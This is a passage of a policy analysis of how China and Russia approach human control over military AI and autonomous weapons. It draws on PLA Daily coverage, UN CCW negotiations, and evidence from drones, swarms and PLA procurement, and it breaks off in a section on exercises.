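The largest count of what the PLA prints about AI and command comes from *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), by Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo. Lim collected more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, and used Chinese keywords to pick out about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. He then searched their full texts for combinations of words and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander, in wording such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

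| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Affirming the human commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Affirmations as a share of all AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

The message about commanders has grown faster than AI coverage as a whole, so enthusiasm for AI has not crowded it out. The difference is smaller when the comparison is limited to articles that link AI to command. This comparison is fairer because many articles about AI deal with logistics or maintenance, where command is not relevant. Lim says the articles linking AI to command roughly tripled. If that means anything from a 2.7-fold to a 3.3-fold increase, the share of them that affirm the commander's authority rose by between 3 and 26 per cent in seven years. The newspaper's position has stayed steady,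 and perhaps become slightly firmer, as its coverage of AI has grown.

The articles also consistently argue that AI may process information and generate and screen options, but that only a human can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Lim found that they make this case in operational terms, about commanders and battlefields, well over 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. He warns against reading too much into the ratio, because an officer who defends the commander's role in professional language may also be defending the officer corps against political interference.

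Keyword counts cannot show how much control an author has in mind. The 2019 article by Yuan Yun and his colleagues would probably count as affirming human control because they want humans to keep the final say over strategy, but they would also let machines run air defence and perhaps much else. Lim also reports that *PLA Daily* authors describe a progression from human in the loop to on the loop to out of the loop, with commanders delegating "bounded autonomy while retaining the authority to intervene". For a weapon with humans out of the loop, retaining that authority makes sense only if the commander sets the bounds beforehand or can return the weapon to closer supervision.

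Lim goes too far in saying that the newspaper insists on the commander's final authority whenever it discusses the question. The same newspaper published Li Minghai's forecast of strategic decisions made without people in the second year of the period Lim covers. Such exceptions may be rare, but Lim doesn't count the articles that favour machine authority, so there is no figure to compare with the 153.

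The studies provide less independent support than their number might suggest, because Iida, Takagi and Lim all relied wholly or largely on *PLA Daily*, whose editors print nothing without institutional authorization. Lim therefore treats the pattern as evidence of "institutional commitment" and makes no claim about what officers believe. That commitment still gives outsiders a public baseline, so a Chinese order that dropped the commander's final say would contradict what the commission's own newspaper has published for its officers since 2018.

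### The Party's reasons for and against relying on people

Party control gives China's leaders a motive to keep humans in charge. At the July 2026 Politburo session, Xi said that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command" (translated in Reuters' *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports*, 2026). The Party makes the army obey largely by indoctrinating, promoting, investigating and punishing officers, and the 2020 textbook has a new section on continuing this political work in wartime. None of these methods works on software. Leaders who fear losing control of their own troops have reason to fear a weapon that picks its own targets and might start a fight the Party didn't want.

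The same fear can also be a reason to use machines. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Five of the six members Xi appointed in 2022 have now gone, leaving Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders. In April Xi told senior officers at the National Defence University to deepen "political rectification", China Daily (2026) reported.

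The American analysts Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that leaders who don't trust this officer corps may turn to AI decision-support systems to make up for its weakness. They drew on procurement documents. Lim contrasts that evidence with the newspaper, where he found almost no support for replacing commanders' judgement. Wang and colleagues include compensating for officers' shortcomings among the uses of AI worth watching, but they don't yet present this as a finding.

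Lim doubts that the remedy would work. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may overstate their units' readiness, and decision-support software would then learn from false reports. The commission's own disciplinary rules of late 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". *PLA Daily* has printed some 340 articles linking AI to the quality of its data, and it mentions data fabrication more and more often, but Lim found no article that connects the purges to the data. He thinks this may only mean that nobody can print one. If he is right, the purges do much more damage to the systems that advise commanders than to targeting software, which learns mostly from sensors and could let weapons find targets by themselves.

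The two motives can operate together, because a leader can distrust his officers and still want human control. Xi could use software to watch theatre commanders more closely and take decisions away from them, while he and his staff kept the final say. Humans would still be in command, but there would be fewer of them, and they would know less about the battlefield and depend more on what the software showed them. An order requiring commanders to follow the system's recommendation, or to justify any departure from it, would be a sign of this. An order preventing weapons from attacking without the consent of an officer of a certain rank would be evidence against it. Neither has appeared in the public literature.

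Competition with the United States pushes China to adopt military AI quickly, whatever the Party thinks of its officers. Liu reported in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that an April 2026 *PLA Daily* commentary said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran and urged faster adoption. Six years earlier, Dahm had similarly found Chinese military authors using American documents to show that the United States meant to dominate military AI. They cited findings of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose final report later warned Americans about China.

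## Read what China and Russia say and do at the UN talks

Chinese officers write for one another in *PLA Daily*, but at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Chinese and Russian diplomats tell other governments what limits they would accept, and then they have to vote. Both governments officially agree that humans must stay in control of weapons, but they disagree with most other countries about what control requires and whether anyone else should define it for them.

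### China's five traits

China set out its main proposal in a working paper in 2022. It would divide autonomous weapons into two groups: states would ban the "unacceptable" ones and regulate the rest to keep "appropriate" human involvement. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, analyses the paper in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). An unacceptable weapon has five traits, which China had first listed in 2018. *China's position on autonomous weapons* gives the meaning of each at that time:

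- *Lethality*: the weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- *Autonomy*: no person intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- *Impossibility of termination*: nobody can stop it after activation.
- *Indiscriminate effects*: it kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the scenario or the target.
- *Evolution*: it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities.

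In 2018 China used the five traits to define lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon that lacked any one of them fell outside the definition. By 2022 China used them to define only the weapons to be banned, so other autonomous weapons could at least be considered for regulation. But Mako reads the ban as applying only to weapons with all five traits, and he found no change in this threshold through the 2025 sessions.

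Suppose the PLA buys a drone that circles over a road, recognizes military lorries in its camera images and dives on them without an operator's approval. Its crew can recall it by radio. The working definition that governments agreed in September 2026 would cover this drone, because it can find, choose and attack a target without its operator. Under the Chinese proposal, the drone is lethal but has none of the other four traits. The crew can use the recall command to intervene during its task and stop it. It attacks only lorries, and its software stays as the engineers left it. The table shows what happens as the designers remove these restraints one by one.

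| Version of the drone | Lethal | No intervention | Cannot be stopped | Indiscriminate | Evolves | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a recall command | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Without a recall command | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Without recall, and learning in the field | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The same, attacking whatever it finds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

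China is willing to ban only weapons that have all five traits, so any weapon the ban covered would have to be indiscriminate. The law of war already forbids such weapons, because an attacker cannot direct them at military targets. Few generals would want one anyway, because they could not stop it or predict what it would learn. The ban would not cover the Israeli Harpy, which nobody can call back, because it attacks only radars that match its library. The PLA would therefore give up almost nothing, so China's willingness to accept the ban is poor evidence of restraint.

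The rules for the second group matter more, because that group would contain nearly every weapon an army might buy. Chinese delegates repeat that these weapons must stay "always under human control". Mako thinks their framing fits a human supervising the weapon, or "on the loop", better than a human approving each attack. The lorry-hunting drone with a recall command would probably pass. It might pass even if jamming were likely to block the recall signal in a war, unless the regulations covered what the drone does when it loses contact. People worry about the wartime use of weapons that a crew can stop in peacetime but not in battle, and the Chinese proposal doesn't settle which group those weapons belong to.

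Mako describes a joint statement in September 2025 by about forty countries that wanted treaty negotiations and, like China, favoured dividing weapons into a banned group and a regulated group. But they would draw the line in a different place, banning weapons that lack human control appropriate to the context. A drone sent to hunt lorries across a whole province, with no recall command, would probably fail that test.

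### "When conditions are ripe"

Chinese diplomats say they want a treaty eventually. In 2024 they supported a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". They used nearly the same words in October 2025 in a speech to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the speech as *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). In it, the delegation said states should first seek consensus on a working description of the weapons and on the scope of the rules.

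Because China named these conditions, outsiders can check them. Governments agreed on a working definition in September 2026, and since the expert group decides by consensus, China must have accepted it or at least not blocked it. The scope of the rules is the only condition still unmet. But China has kept the right to judge when conditions are mature. Both a government that sincerely wanted a careful treaty and one that wanted to postpone a treaty forever without opposing it could use this formula.

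China's State Council Information Office (2025) made a firmer commitment to human control in the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, released on 27 November 2025. In the passage on military AI, the Chinese government writes that humans must take ultimate responsibility and calls it essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions".

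The government does not explain which weapons are "relevant" or what counts as control, and a statement of what is essential for all countries is not an order to the PLA. But unlike the ban China proposed in 2022, the white paper's sentence is not limited to weapons that have all five traits at once. If the PLA fielded the drone with no recall command and no limits on where or how long it searched for targets, it would not breach the proposed ban, but it would be hard to reconcile with the white paper. The white paper is therefore the better baseline for judging whether China has abandoned human control, in the sense of breaking a public commitment.

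In the same passage, China promises that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". The government adds that it is advancing its "military intelligence", which evidently means intelligentization and not spying, in line with global military trends, and that it is prepared for worst-case scenarios. An American planner will recognize this reasoning, by which each side can build what it fears the other may build and describe it as precaution.

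The passage does not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons. The section on outer space, by contrast, calls a legally binding agreement "the fundamental solution" to an arms race there, and notes that China and Russia submitted a draft treaty in 2008 and updated it in 2014. China is evidently able to propose a treaty text when it wants one. In a working paper for the members of the CCW, also dated 27 November 2025, China (2025) again did not mention a binding instrument. It called the CCW the most appropriate forum, supported further discussion and asked for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. The two omissions suggest that China is in no hurry for the treaty it supports, but coming a month after the First Committee speech, they don't amount to a change of policy.

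### Russia's list of ways to keep control

Russian diplomats have never claimed to want a treaty on these weapons. *No New Rules Needed* (Mako, Lieber Institute, 2026) summarizes their March 2024 working paper as holding that humans must remain accountable for the use of lethal force, and that each state decides for itself how to ensure this. In Russia's view, legal responsibility lies with the commander or official who assigns a mission and orders its execution. That person need not be in the loop for every engagement, it holds, because he can oversee the mission by planning it and keeping the power to abort it.

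Russia rejects any common standard for how much control people must keep. Its diplomats have repeatedly called proposed standards, such as "meaningful human control", inappropriate and unrelated to existing law. They argue that the law of war already covers every autonomous weapon anyone might build. They say the safeguard is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. They also argue that good autonomous weapons could spare civilians, since software does not get tired or stressed.

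Russia restated these views in June 2026, in a paper for UN consultations on military AI. It wrote that states decide the forms of human control at the national level, and that control is "not necessarily ensured exclusively through direct control". It then listed possible methods. A state can make the system more reliable, test it in realistic conditions and let only trained people operate it. It can limit the types of target, the duration of the operation, the area and the scale of use. It can make sure people can intervene and switch the system off in time. It can also supervise how factories make the parts and how workers later dismantle and dispose of them.

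Some of these are real restraints. Limits on targets, time and area are how humans exercise control in advance, and the expert group's December 2025 draft contained nearly the same limits. Russia denies that control must be direct, and Türkiye put a similar reservation on record in Geneva. Other items on the list have little to do with the decision to attack. Careful manufacture, for example, makes a drone less likely to malfunction but does not give anyone control over what it attacks.

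Russia sets no minimum. The June paper does not distinguish between a Russian officer who confines the lorry-hunting drone, which has no recall command, to ten kilometres of road for an hour and one who lets it roam a whole region until its battery runs out. Both could point to items on the list, though the second could do so only if his crew had passed its training course and the factory had passed its inspections.

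Russia's insistence on accountability does not close this gap. Command authority includes both making the final decision and answering for it. A state can guarantee the second by making whoever ordered the mission legally responsible for the result, even if that officer could not have known what the weapon would strike. A Russian commander might then be fully accountable for an attack he had no real control over.

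Russia has had a written domestic policy since 2022, a "concept" for how its armed forces should develop and use weapons with AI. Mako says it sets internal guidelines for human accountability, and adds that Russian criminal law provides penalties for breaches of the law of war. A year before the concept appeared, the American AI commission had inferred that Russia probably had no procedures equivalent to the Pentagon's, partly because it had published no policy. The concept weakens that inference. But guidelines on who is accountable don't establish who must approve an attack, so the concept doesn't show whether Russia lets machines decide on attacks.

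The June paper is more precise about what Russia will not discuss. It calls talks on prohibitions premature until states agree on basic terms, including the definition of AI. According to the paper, ethics and human rights law would only complicate the debate. It dismisses "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective and non-legal categories, although increased reliability is the first item on its own list of ways to keep control. These positions are consistent if Russia objects to other governments judging whether its weapons are reliable.

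Russia makes that suspicion explicit in the paper when it attacks the idea of "responsible" military AI. Its diplomats ask who would determine whether a state's use is responsible, and by what criteria. They suspect that a group of leading countries would write rules to suit themselves and restrain the countries they consider undesirable. The question of who decides is fair, but Russia makes it hard to answer because, in the same paper, it wants any exchange of information about military AI to be voluntary and points out that Article 36 obliges nobody to share the results of a review. Mako likewise complains that China tells outsiders very little about its weapons reviews, and he notes that other major powers are similarly secretive.

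### What the delegations voted for and deleted

On 6 November 2025 the First Committee voted on a resolution urging states to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons before the 2026 review conference. It passed with 156 votes. China abstained, and Russia and the United States voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that Russia and the United States also opposed a separate resolution on military AI that year, along with Burundi, Israel and North Korea. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but warned that the new one could lead towards a global governance regime.

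How delegates negotiate the text of an agreement reveals more than how they vote, because it shows which obligations they want to avoid. The expert group's 2023 mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By September 2026, more than seventy countries considered the result a good enough basis for negotiations. The group then met to adopt its final report.

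IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day of the UN talks. It relays a Washington Post report based on documents and on three people who knew about the closed-door talks. The two delegations removed a provision requiring humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. They also removed the requirement that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and a provision on ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch, which wants binding rules, found that the final report also no longer referred to the design and development of the weapons, or to explainability and traceability, and that it mentioned only the law of war where earlier versions had mentioned international law in general.

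Most of these deletions closely follow Russia's June paper, in which it objected to reliability, explainability and traceability, to ethics and to human rights law. Russia also asked states to discuss how armed forces apply AI rather than the technology itself. It did not explicitly ask in that paper for the human review to be deleted, although the deletion fits its view that control need not be direct. IANS attributes that deletion to both the Russian and US delegations, so outsiders cannot tell which wanted it more.

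The deletion also doesn't show that either army has stopped reviewing targets. A rule that humans must review every target AI identifies would be awkward for any navy with a Phalanx gun, which has to fire at an incoming missile before anyone could study the target. But a delegation worried only about missile defence could have asked for an exception, and IANS mentions no such request. It is more likely that both governments wanted to keep more freedom than existing defensive guns require, whether or not they intend to use it.

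The agreed text still states that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. According to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed to the text. Under the consensus rule, China, Russia and the United States could each have blocked it, and none did. All three have therefore accepted the principle in a shared document, but not any particular way of carrying it out.

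On 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted again, this time on a call for the CCW to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports 163 votes in favour, five against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel) and nine abstentions. China was not among the five, so it voted in favour, abstained or did not vote.

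Russia began the review conference in November by blocking its agenda. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* that diplomats had expected Russia to object to the practice of letting observer organizations speak, above all the European Union. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reported that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. The conference worked from a slower plan that allowed until 2028.

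Løvold writes that by Thursday evening every operative part of this plan was in square brackets, which usually means that states disagree. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the supporters of a treaty began to make concessions. They first accepted an instrument that would presumably become a protocol, instead of a protocol itself, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". The Russian head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had not instructed him to agree to any negotiations. In the early hours of Saturday the conference settled on the word "elaborate".

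Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors. But the Associated Press described the same result in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). States agreed to develop a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The outcome is close to what Russia asked for in June, when it wanted the expert group to continue after 2026 under a new mandate and called talks on prohibitions premature.

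Neither Løvold's account of the last night nor the Associated Press report mentions China. Campaigners who named the opponents of a treaty that autumn also left China out. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said about a dozen countries were opposed, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Lex International's September list also included India.

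China's low profile could mean that it was content with negotiations. It could equally mean that China disliked the text but could stay silent and let Russia, which was certain to refuse, take the blame. Its silence therefore doesn't show whether it wanted a treaty.

| Occasion | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 vote on completing the elements of an instrument | Abstained | Against | Against |
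| September 2026 report of the expert group | Accepted the final text | Accepted it after having safeguards removed | Accepted it after having safeguards removed |
| October 2026 vote on moving to negotiations | Not among those against | Against | Against |
| November 2026 review conference | Accepted "elaborate"; not named as an objector | Refused "negotiate" | Accused by activists of blocking stronger language |

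The American delegation in Geneva was on the same side as Russia each time, so Russia's conduct there doesn't by itself prove bad intentions. China, the rival that American officials mention most, has been the least obstructive of the three countries.

### What refusing a treaty proves

A state may refuse to promise human control even if it intends to keep it. When the United States voted against the resolution in November 2025, the Pentagon's directive still required appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

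States may refuse for several reasons unrelated to giving up human control. They may doubt that anyone could verify a rival's compliance, since the relevant limits are in software. They may want to protect defensive weapons they already have or, like Russia, fear that others will write the rules to suit themselves. BTW Media reports that Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" after the United States and China declined to join the declaration on military AI in Spain. He said countries support responsible AI in theory but fear a disadvantage if their adversaries do not follow the same rules. A government in that position might refuse to sign even if it kept all its existing human checks.

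Support for a treaty doesn't prove restraint either. A country with no autonomous weapons gives up nothing by voting for a ban, and China could sign its own five-trait ban without changing its procurement plans. A refusal would be useful evidence only if states that had abandoned human control refused much more often than states that had kept it. The difference is probably small, since the United States is among the most consistent opponents of a treaty.

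Loose wording makes the inference look stronger than it is. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, describes the United States and China as "abandoning initiatives" meant to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare. That is a reasonable description of their diplomacy, at least for the declaration in Spain. But a reader who remembers only the word "abandoning" may conclude that the two countries have given up human control of their weapons, and a missing signature is not evidence of that.

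Mako would object that this is too lenient on China. He argues that because China's definition covers only weapons with all five traits, it excludes a wide range of autonomous weapons from the ban, many of which China is developing. On this view, the definition is deliberately narrow so that China can voice humanitarian principles while keeping its programmes legal and leaving the PLA room for whatever it decides to build. He expects no change because he sees no outside pressure strong enough to cause one.

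This argument is better than the one from refusal alone because it depends on the details of what China would exempt. It is a convincing account of what China wants to remain free to do, since the definition is so narrow that it's hard to think of another reason to require all five traits. But Mako thinks the exempted weapons fit a model in which humans supervise and can intervene, and a state that fields supervised weapons has not given up control. China may also want to keep the option open without planning to use it. Inferring the PLA's intentions from the definition requires evidence about the weapons themselves.

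The argument also applies to the United States and Russia, whose delegates deleted the human review of AI-selected targets. If a narrow Chinese definition suggests that China is protecting planned weapons, the deletion suggests the same about these two countries, arguably more strongly, because it concerned a particular human decision.

Positions taken in Geneva are more useful as commitments to check later conduct against. China's white paper contains a commitment that can be checked, because a weapon that nobody could stop and nobody had confined in advance would contradict it. Russia's papers commit it to very little, because they let each state choose its own form of control and count factory inspection among the choices. Anyone who accuses Russia of abandoning control will therefore have to show a change in what its forces do.

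The expert group's new mandate will also test what China says about ripe conditions. States have a working definition and now have to agree on the scope of the rules. If they do that by 2028 and Chinese delegates still say conditions aren't ripe, Mako's reading will look right. It will look much weaker if China backs a prohibition broad enough to cover the lorry-hunting drone if it had no recall command.

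## Check what the Chinese military is building, buying and testing

China's proposed ban would leave the PLA free to build almost any autonomous weapon, but that doesn't mean it is building them. The public evidence ranges in reliability from sales brochures, in which companies can easily exaggerate, to drone wreckage, which is hard to fake and proves that somebody flew the drone in a war. Parades, research papers, tenders, exercises and the Pentagon's assessments fall in between. Nearly all of this evidence is about what machines can do rather than who approves an attack.

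### The drone behind the 2019 claim

Mark Esper said in 2019 that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous, but he didn't name a model. In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, the PLA specialist Elsa Kania (2020) thought he may have meant one made by Ziyan, the Zhuhai company that makes the Blowfish, a small electric helicopter. The A3 version weighs 38 kilograms and can carry 15 kilograms of weapons, such as small rockets or a rack of mortar shells, according to *MAKS 2019*, Air Recognition's report from a Moscow air show.

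In 2019, Ziyan told Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, that up to ten of the helicopters take off at the push of a button, form a swarm, avoid one another and fly to "their designated target". They then attack together autonomously, but only "once they receive an order to attack". This wording fits two readings. In the simpler one, a person chooses the target and gives the order, and the swarm works out how to carry it out, something like terminal guidance for ten aircraft at once. In the other, the "designated target" could be a whole area, and the swarm would pick out the vehicles or people in it, which would make the Blowfish an autonomous weapon.

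Other descriptions are less precise. *Ziyan UAV Blowfish A2 Attack Drone*, on the gadget site Mikeshouts, said that the earlier A2 could "autonomously perform complex combat missions", including strikes. Army Recognition reported that an A3 swarm can hold its formation and avoid collisions even when it receives no signal from the ground. That claim is about flying, and a drone that can keep its place during jamming can't necessarily select targets. A reader who combined the two descriptions might conclude that the Blowfish keeps choosing targets after it loses contact, but neither description claims this.

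Ziyan's drone sales are better documented than the drones' autonomy. At the 2018 Zhuhai air show, a Ziyan manager handed out brochures for the Blowfish A2 and offered to fit it with an AK-47 or a machine gun. *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft*, an Agence France-Presse story published by Global Village Space, reported that Abu Dhabi was already a customer and that Saudi Arabia and Pakistan were still in talks. In Moscow the following year, a company spokesperson said the military version "should be starting its deployment" with Emirati forces, according to Genty-Boudry's *MAKS 2019*. The summary above that article said the deployment was already under way, as did Air Recognition. *ZIYAN Secures 10-Year Strategic Partnership for Middle East Operations* (Hannam, 2026) reported that in February 2026 Ziyan gave a firm in the United Arab Emirates a ten-year contract for repairs and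 after-sales service on Blowfish drones in the Middle East.

The PLA is also a customer. *PLAGF's Tibet Military District orders new VTOL UAVs, says report* (Dominguez) cites Chinese state media as saying that the PLA's command in Tibet had ordered an undisclosed number of A2s, probably in 2020. Ziyan said its drones could carry supplies, scout and fly "tactical strike missions" on the plateau.

By its own account, Ziyan has advertised drones that attack together on command, found a customer in the Gulf and taken an order from the PLA. None of these reports describes a Blowfish attacking anything. Esper described the advertising accurately, but the Blowfish is poor evidence that China exports machines that choose whom to kill.

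### Parades and state television

A parade shows that a piece of equipment exists, or at least that a full-sized model of it does. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA's September 2025 parade prominently displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. But a parade can't show which mode a weapon will use. Kania quotes a senior designer at CASIC, a state-owned missile maker, who said commanders would be able to control future cruise missiles in real time or use "a fire-and-forget mode".

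State television is slightly more informative because it shows equipment in operation. 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong AI drone swarm* describes a broadcast in which one soldier controls 200 drones. The launch vehicle can release 48 of them at once, and they can keep cooperating after losing contact with the operator. EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026) describes a demonstration with one operator and 96 drones as a precision strike test.

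If an operator needs ten seconds to check a target, checking 96 targets one after another would take 16 minutes, and checking 200 would take more than half an hour. If the drones all reached their targets within the same minute, the operator could check only six. One person therefore can't approve each attack separately in a mass strike, unless most of the drones are scouts or decoys, or many of them share a target.

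Television footage of a drone swarm wouldn't show how much the operator decided before launch. The operator might have chosen every target, for example by giving the swarm the positions of eight known radars and letting the drones decide only which of them hits which. A human would then still have made the most important decision, which is what to attack. The same footage could show a swarm that was told only to attack "vehicles" along a stretch of coast, which would leave much more of that decision to the drones.

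Cooperation after the link fails is equally ambiguous. The drones might finish attacking the targets on their list, search for new ones, or keep formation and fly home. An outsider can't tell from film of a swarm in flight which of these the software permits.

### Papers and patents

The boldest descriptions of Chinese autonomy come from research. In 2026 several outlets reported on HG-STR, an algorithm for controlling drone swarms. It represents friendly drones, search areas and possible targets as three kinds of point in a network, whereas older algorithms treat all incoming information in much the same way. SOFX's *China unveils AI drone swarm algorithm* reports that the researchers achieved a "100 percent kill rate" in simulations, by their own account, and quotes a source in Beijing who imagined sending swarms into a jammed area with "a single final order: find and kill them all". IBTimes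 UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* reports the researchers' view that such fleets could eventually operate where no human command can reach them.

A commander would approve the attack with one order, and nobody would approve anything after that. The swarm would be an autonomous weapon, and "all enemy targets" is about as loose a limit as a commander could set. If the PLA fielded it on those terms, that would be hard to reconcile with the 2025 white paper's statement that weapons must be under human control. So far, though, the evidence is a simulation result. A simulation includes civilians, decoys and surrendering soldiers only if a programmer adds them, so a perfect score doesn't show that the swarm is reliable enough for an officer to release near his own troops.

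Most military AI research is less dramatic. Recorded Future (2025) found a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a language model on intelligence from spies, intercepted signals and satellites. The model was meant to improve decisions during operations, so it would advise whoever approves attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This partly supports Emil Michael's complaint that China copies American AI, but it isn't evidence about human control.

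### What the PLA asks companies to supply

Procurement notices are better evidence than research papers because they show what a military unit is prepared to pay for. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has collected many of them. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* examined contracts from 2020, and its *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identified the companies and institutes that won later contracts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined requests for proposals, in which the PLA describes what it wants and invites bids. The newest findings are in an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

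| Published | Documents | Period | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Nearly 350 AI-related contracts | 2020 | About 1.9% of public PLA contracts from April to November involved AI or autonomy; AI spending probably exceeded $1.6 billion a year |
| September 2025 | 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards | 2023–24 | 1,560 organizations won a contract; 338 won at least two |
| February 2026 | More than 9,000 AI-related requests | 2023–24 | Wide experimentation; no requests for major weapons |
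| April 2026 | Thousands of AI-related documents | About three years | The PLA wants commercial language models, including one to help command unmanned vehicles |

For the February study, Probasco and colleagues used keywords and an OpenAI language model to pick out the requests related to AI. The model translated these requests, and the researchers read a large subset, checking the Chinese originals. They didn't count requests by purpose because many were vague or served several purposes, so the study doesn't show what share of the PLA's AI requests is about targeting. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers withheld citations because the documents are sensitive, so outsiders can't easily check their reading.

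Their most useful finding for human control is that the PLA's targeting requests were mostly for help with the steps before the decision to attack. In the US military's six-step division of targeting, these are finding a target, fixing its position and identity, and tracking it. The remaining steps are choosing a weapon and a moment, attacking, and assessing the damage. A few requests were for help with damage assessment.

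The PLA's published requests would probably not include software that fires a missile even if the PLA planned to let AI make that decision. The PLA published these requests largely to attract companies that had not worked with it before, and it is unlikely to ask a newcomer for such software. The study also leaves out classified documents and defers most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later report. State-owned firms and established research institutes still lead in AI contracts, and they could receive the most sensitive work in secret.

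Some of the requests come closer to the decision. The PLA wanted software to help missiles tell targets from background clutter and to improve the homing of torpedoes. Both would be terminal guidance if an officer had already chosen the targets. The PLA also wanted software to recognize camouflaged people, a kind of target recognition that could alert a sentry or trigger a weapon. It also requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, which raises the same problem as the televised swarms.

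Language models now appear in these documents too. *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, cites a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that indicated the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick found a request for a DeepSeek-based command system for a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. Such a system would move a decision about force from a person to software if it chose which vehicle attacks what, but not if it only turned an officer's typed order into routes for each vehicle.

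Ground robots are a simpler case, at least in these studies. McFaul and Bresnick mention tenders for robot dogs made by Unitree, a Chinese company, and Probasco and colleagues found requests for robot dogs to observe and patrol. A robot that only carries a camera makes no attacks that a human would need to approve. Kania reported in 2020 that the PLA had converted old tanks to run by remote control "or with some degree of autonomy". Under remote control, the crew approves each shot much as it did from inside the turret. A tank with some autonomy could drive itself to a firing position or pick its own targets, and outsiders need to know which it does before deciding whether to worry.

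Decision aids feature prominently in the February study. The PLA asked for software to forecast political crises, combine intelligence and help commanders plan. An officer would still formally approve any attack, but a tender can't show how often officers reject the software's proposals.

A request also doesn't prove that anyone delivered what the PLA asked for. Many of the requests had small budgets, and the deadlines were often only three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which projects worked or whether units adopted them. Some bids are also dishonest. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the PLA banned Shanxi 100 Trust, an information technology firm with 266 employees, from military procurement for a year because it had submitted falsified bidding documents.

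### Exercises and the Pentagon's yearly report

In an exercise, soldiers have to make the equipment work. *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes one in which the PLA used the Intelligent Precision Strike System, made by the state-owned arms company Norinco. The system sent out drones and used their data to model the battlefield and track targets. It then drew up strike plans, distributed firing information and carried out follow-up strikes.

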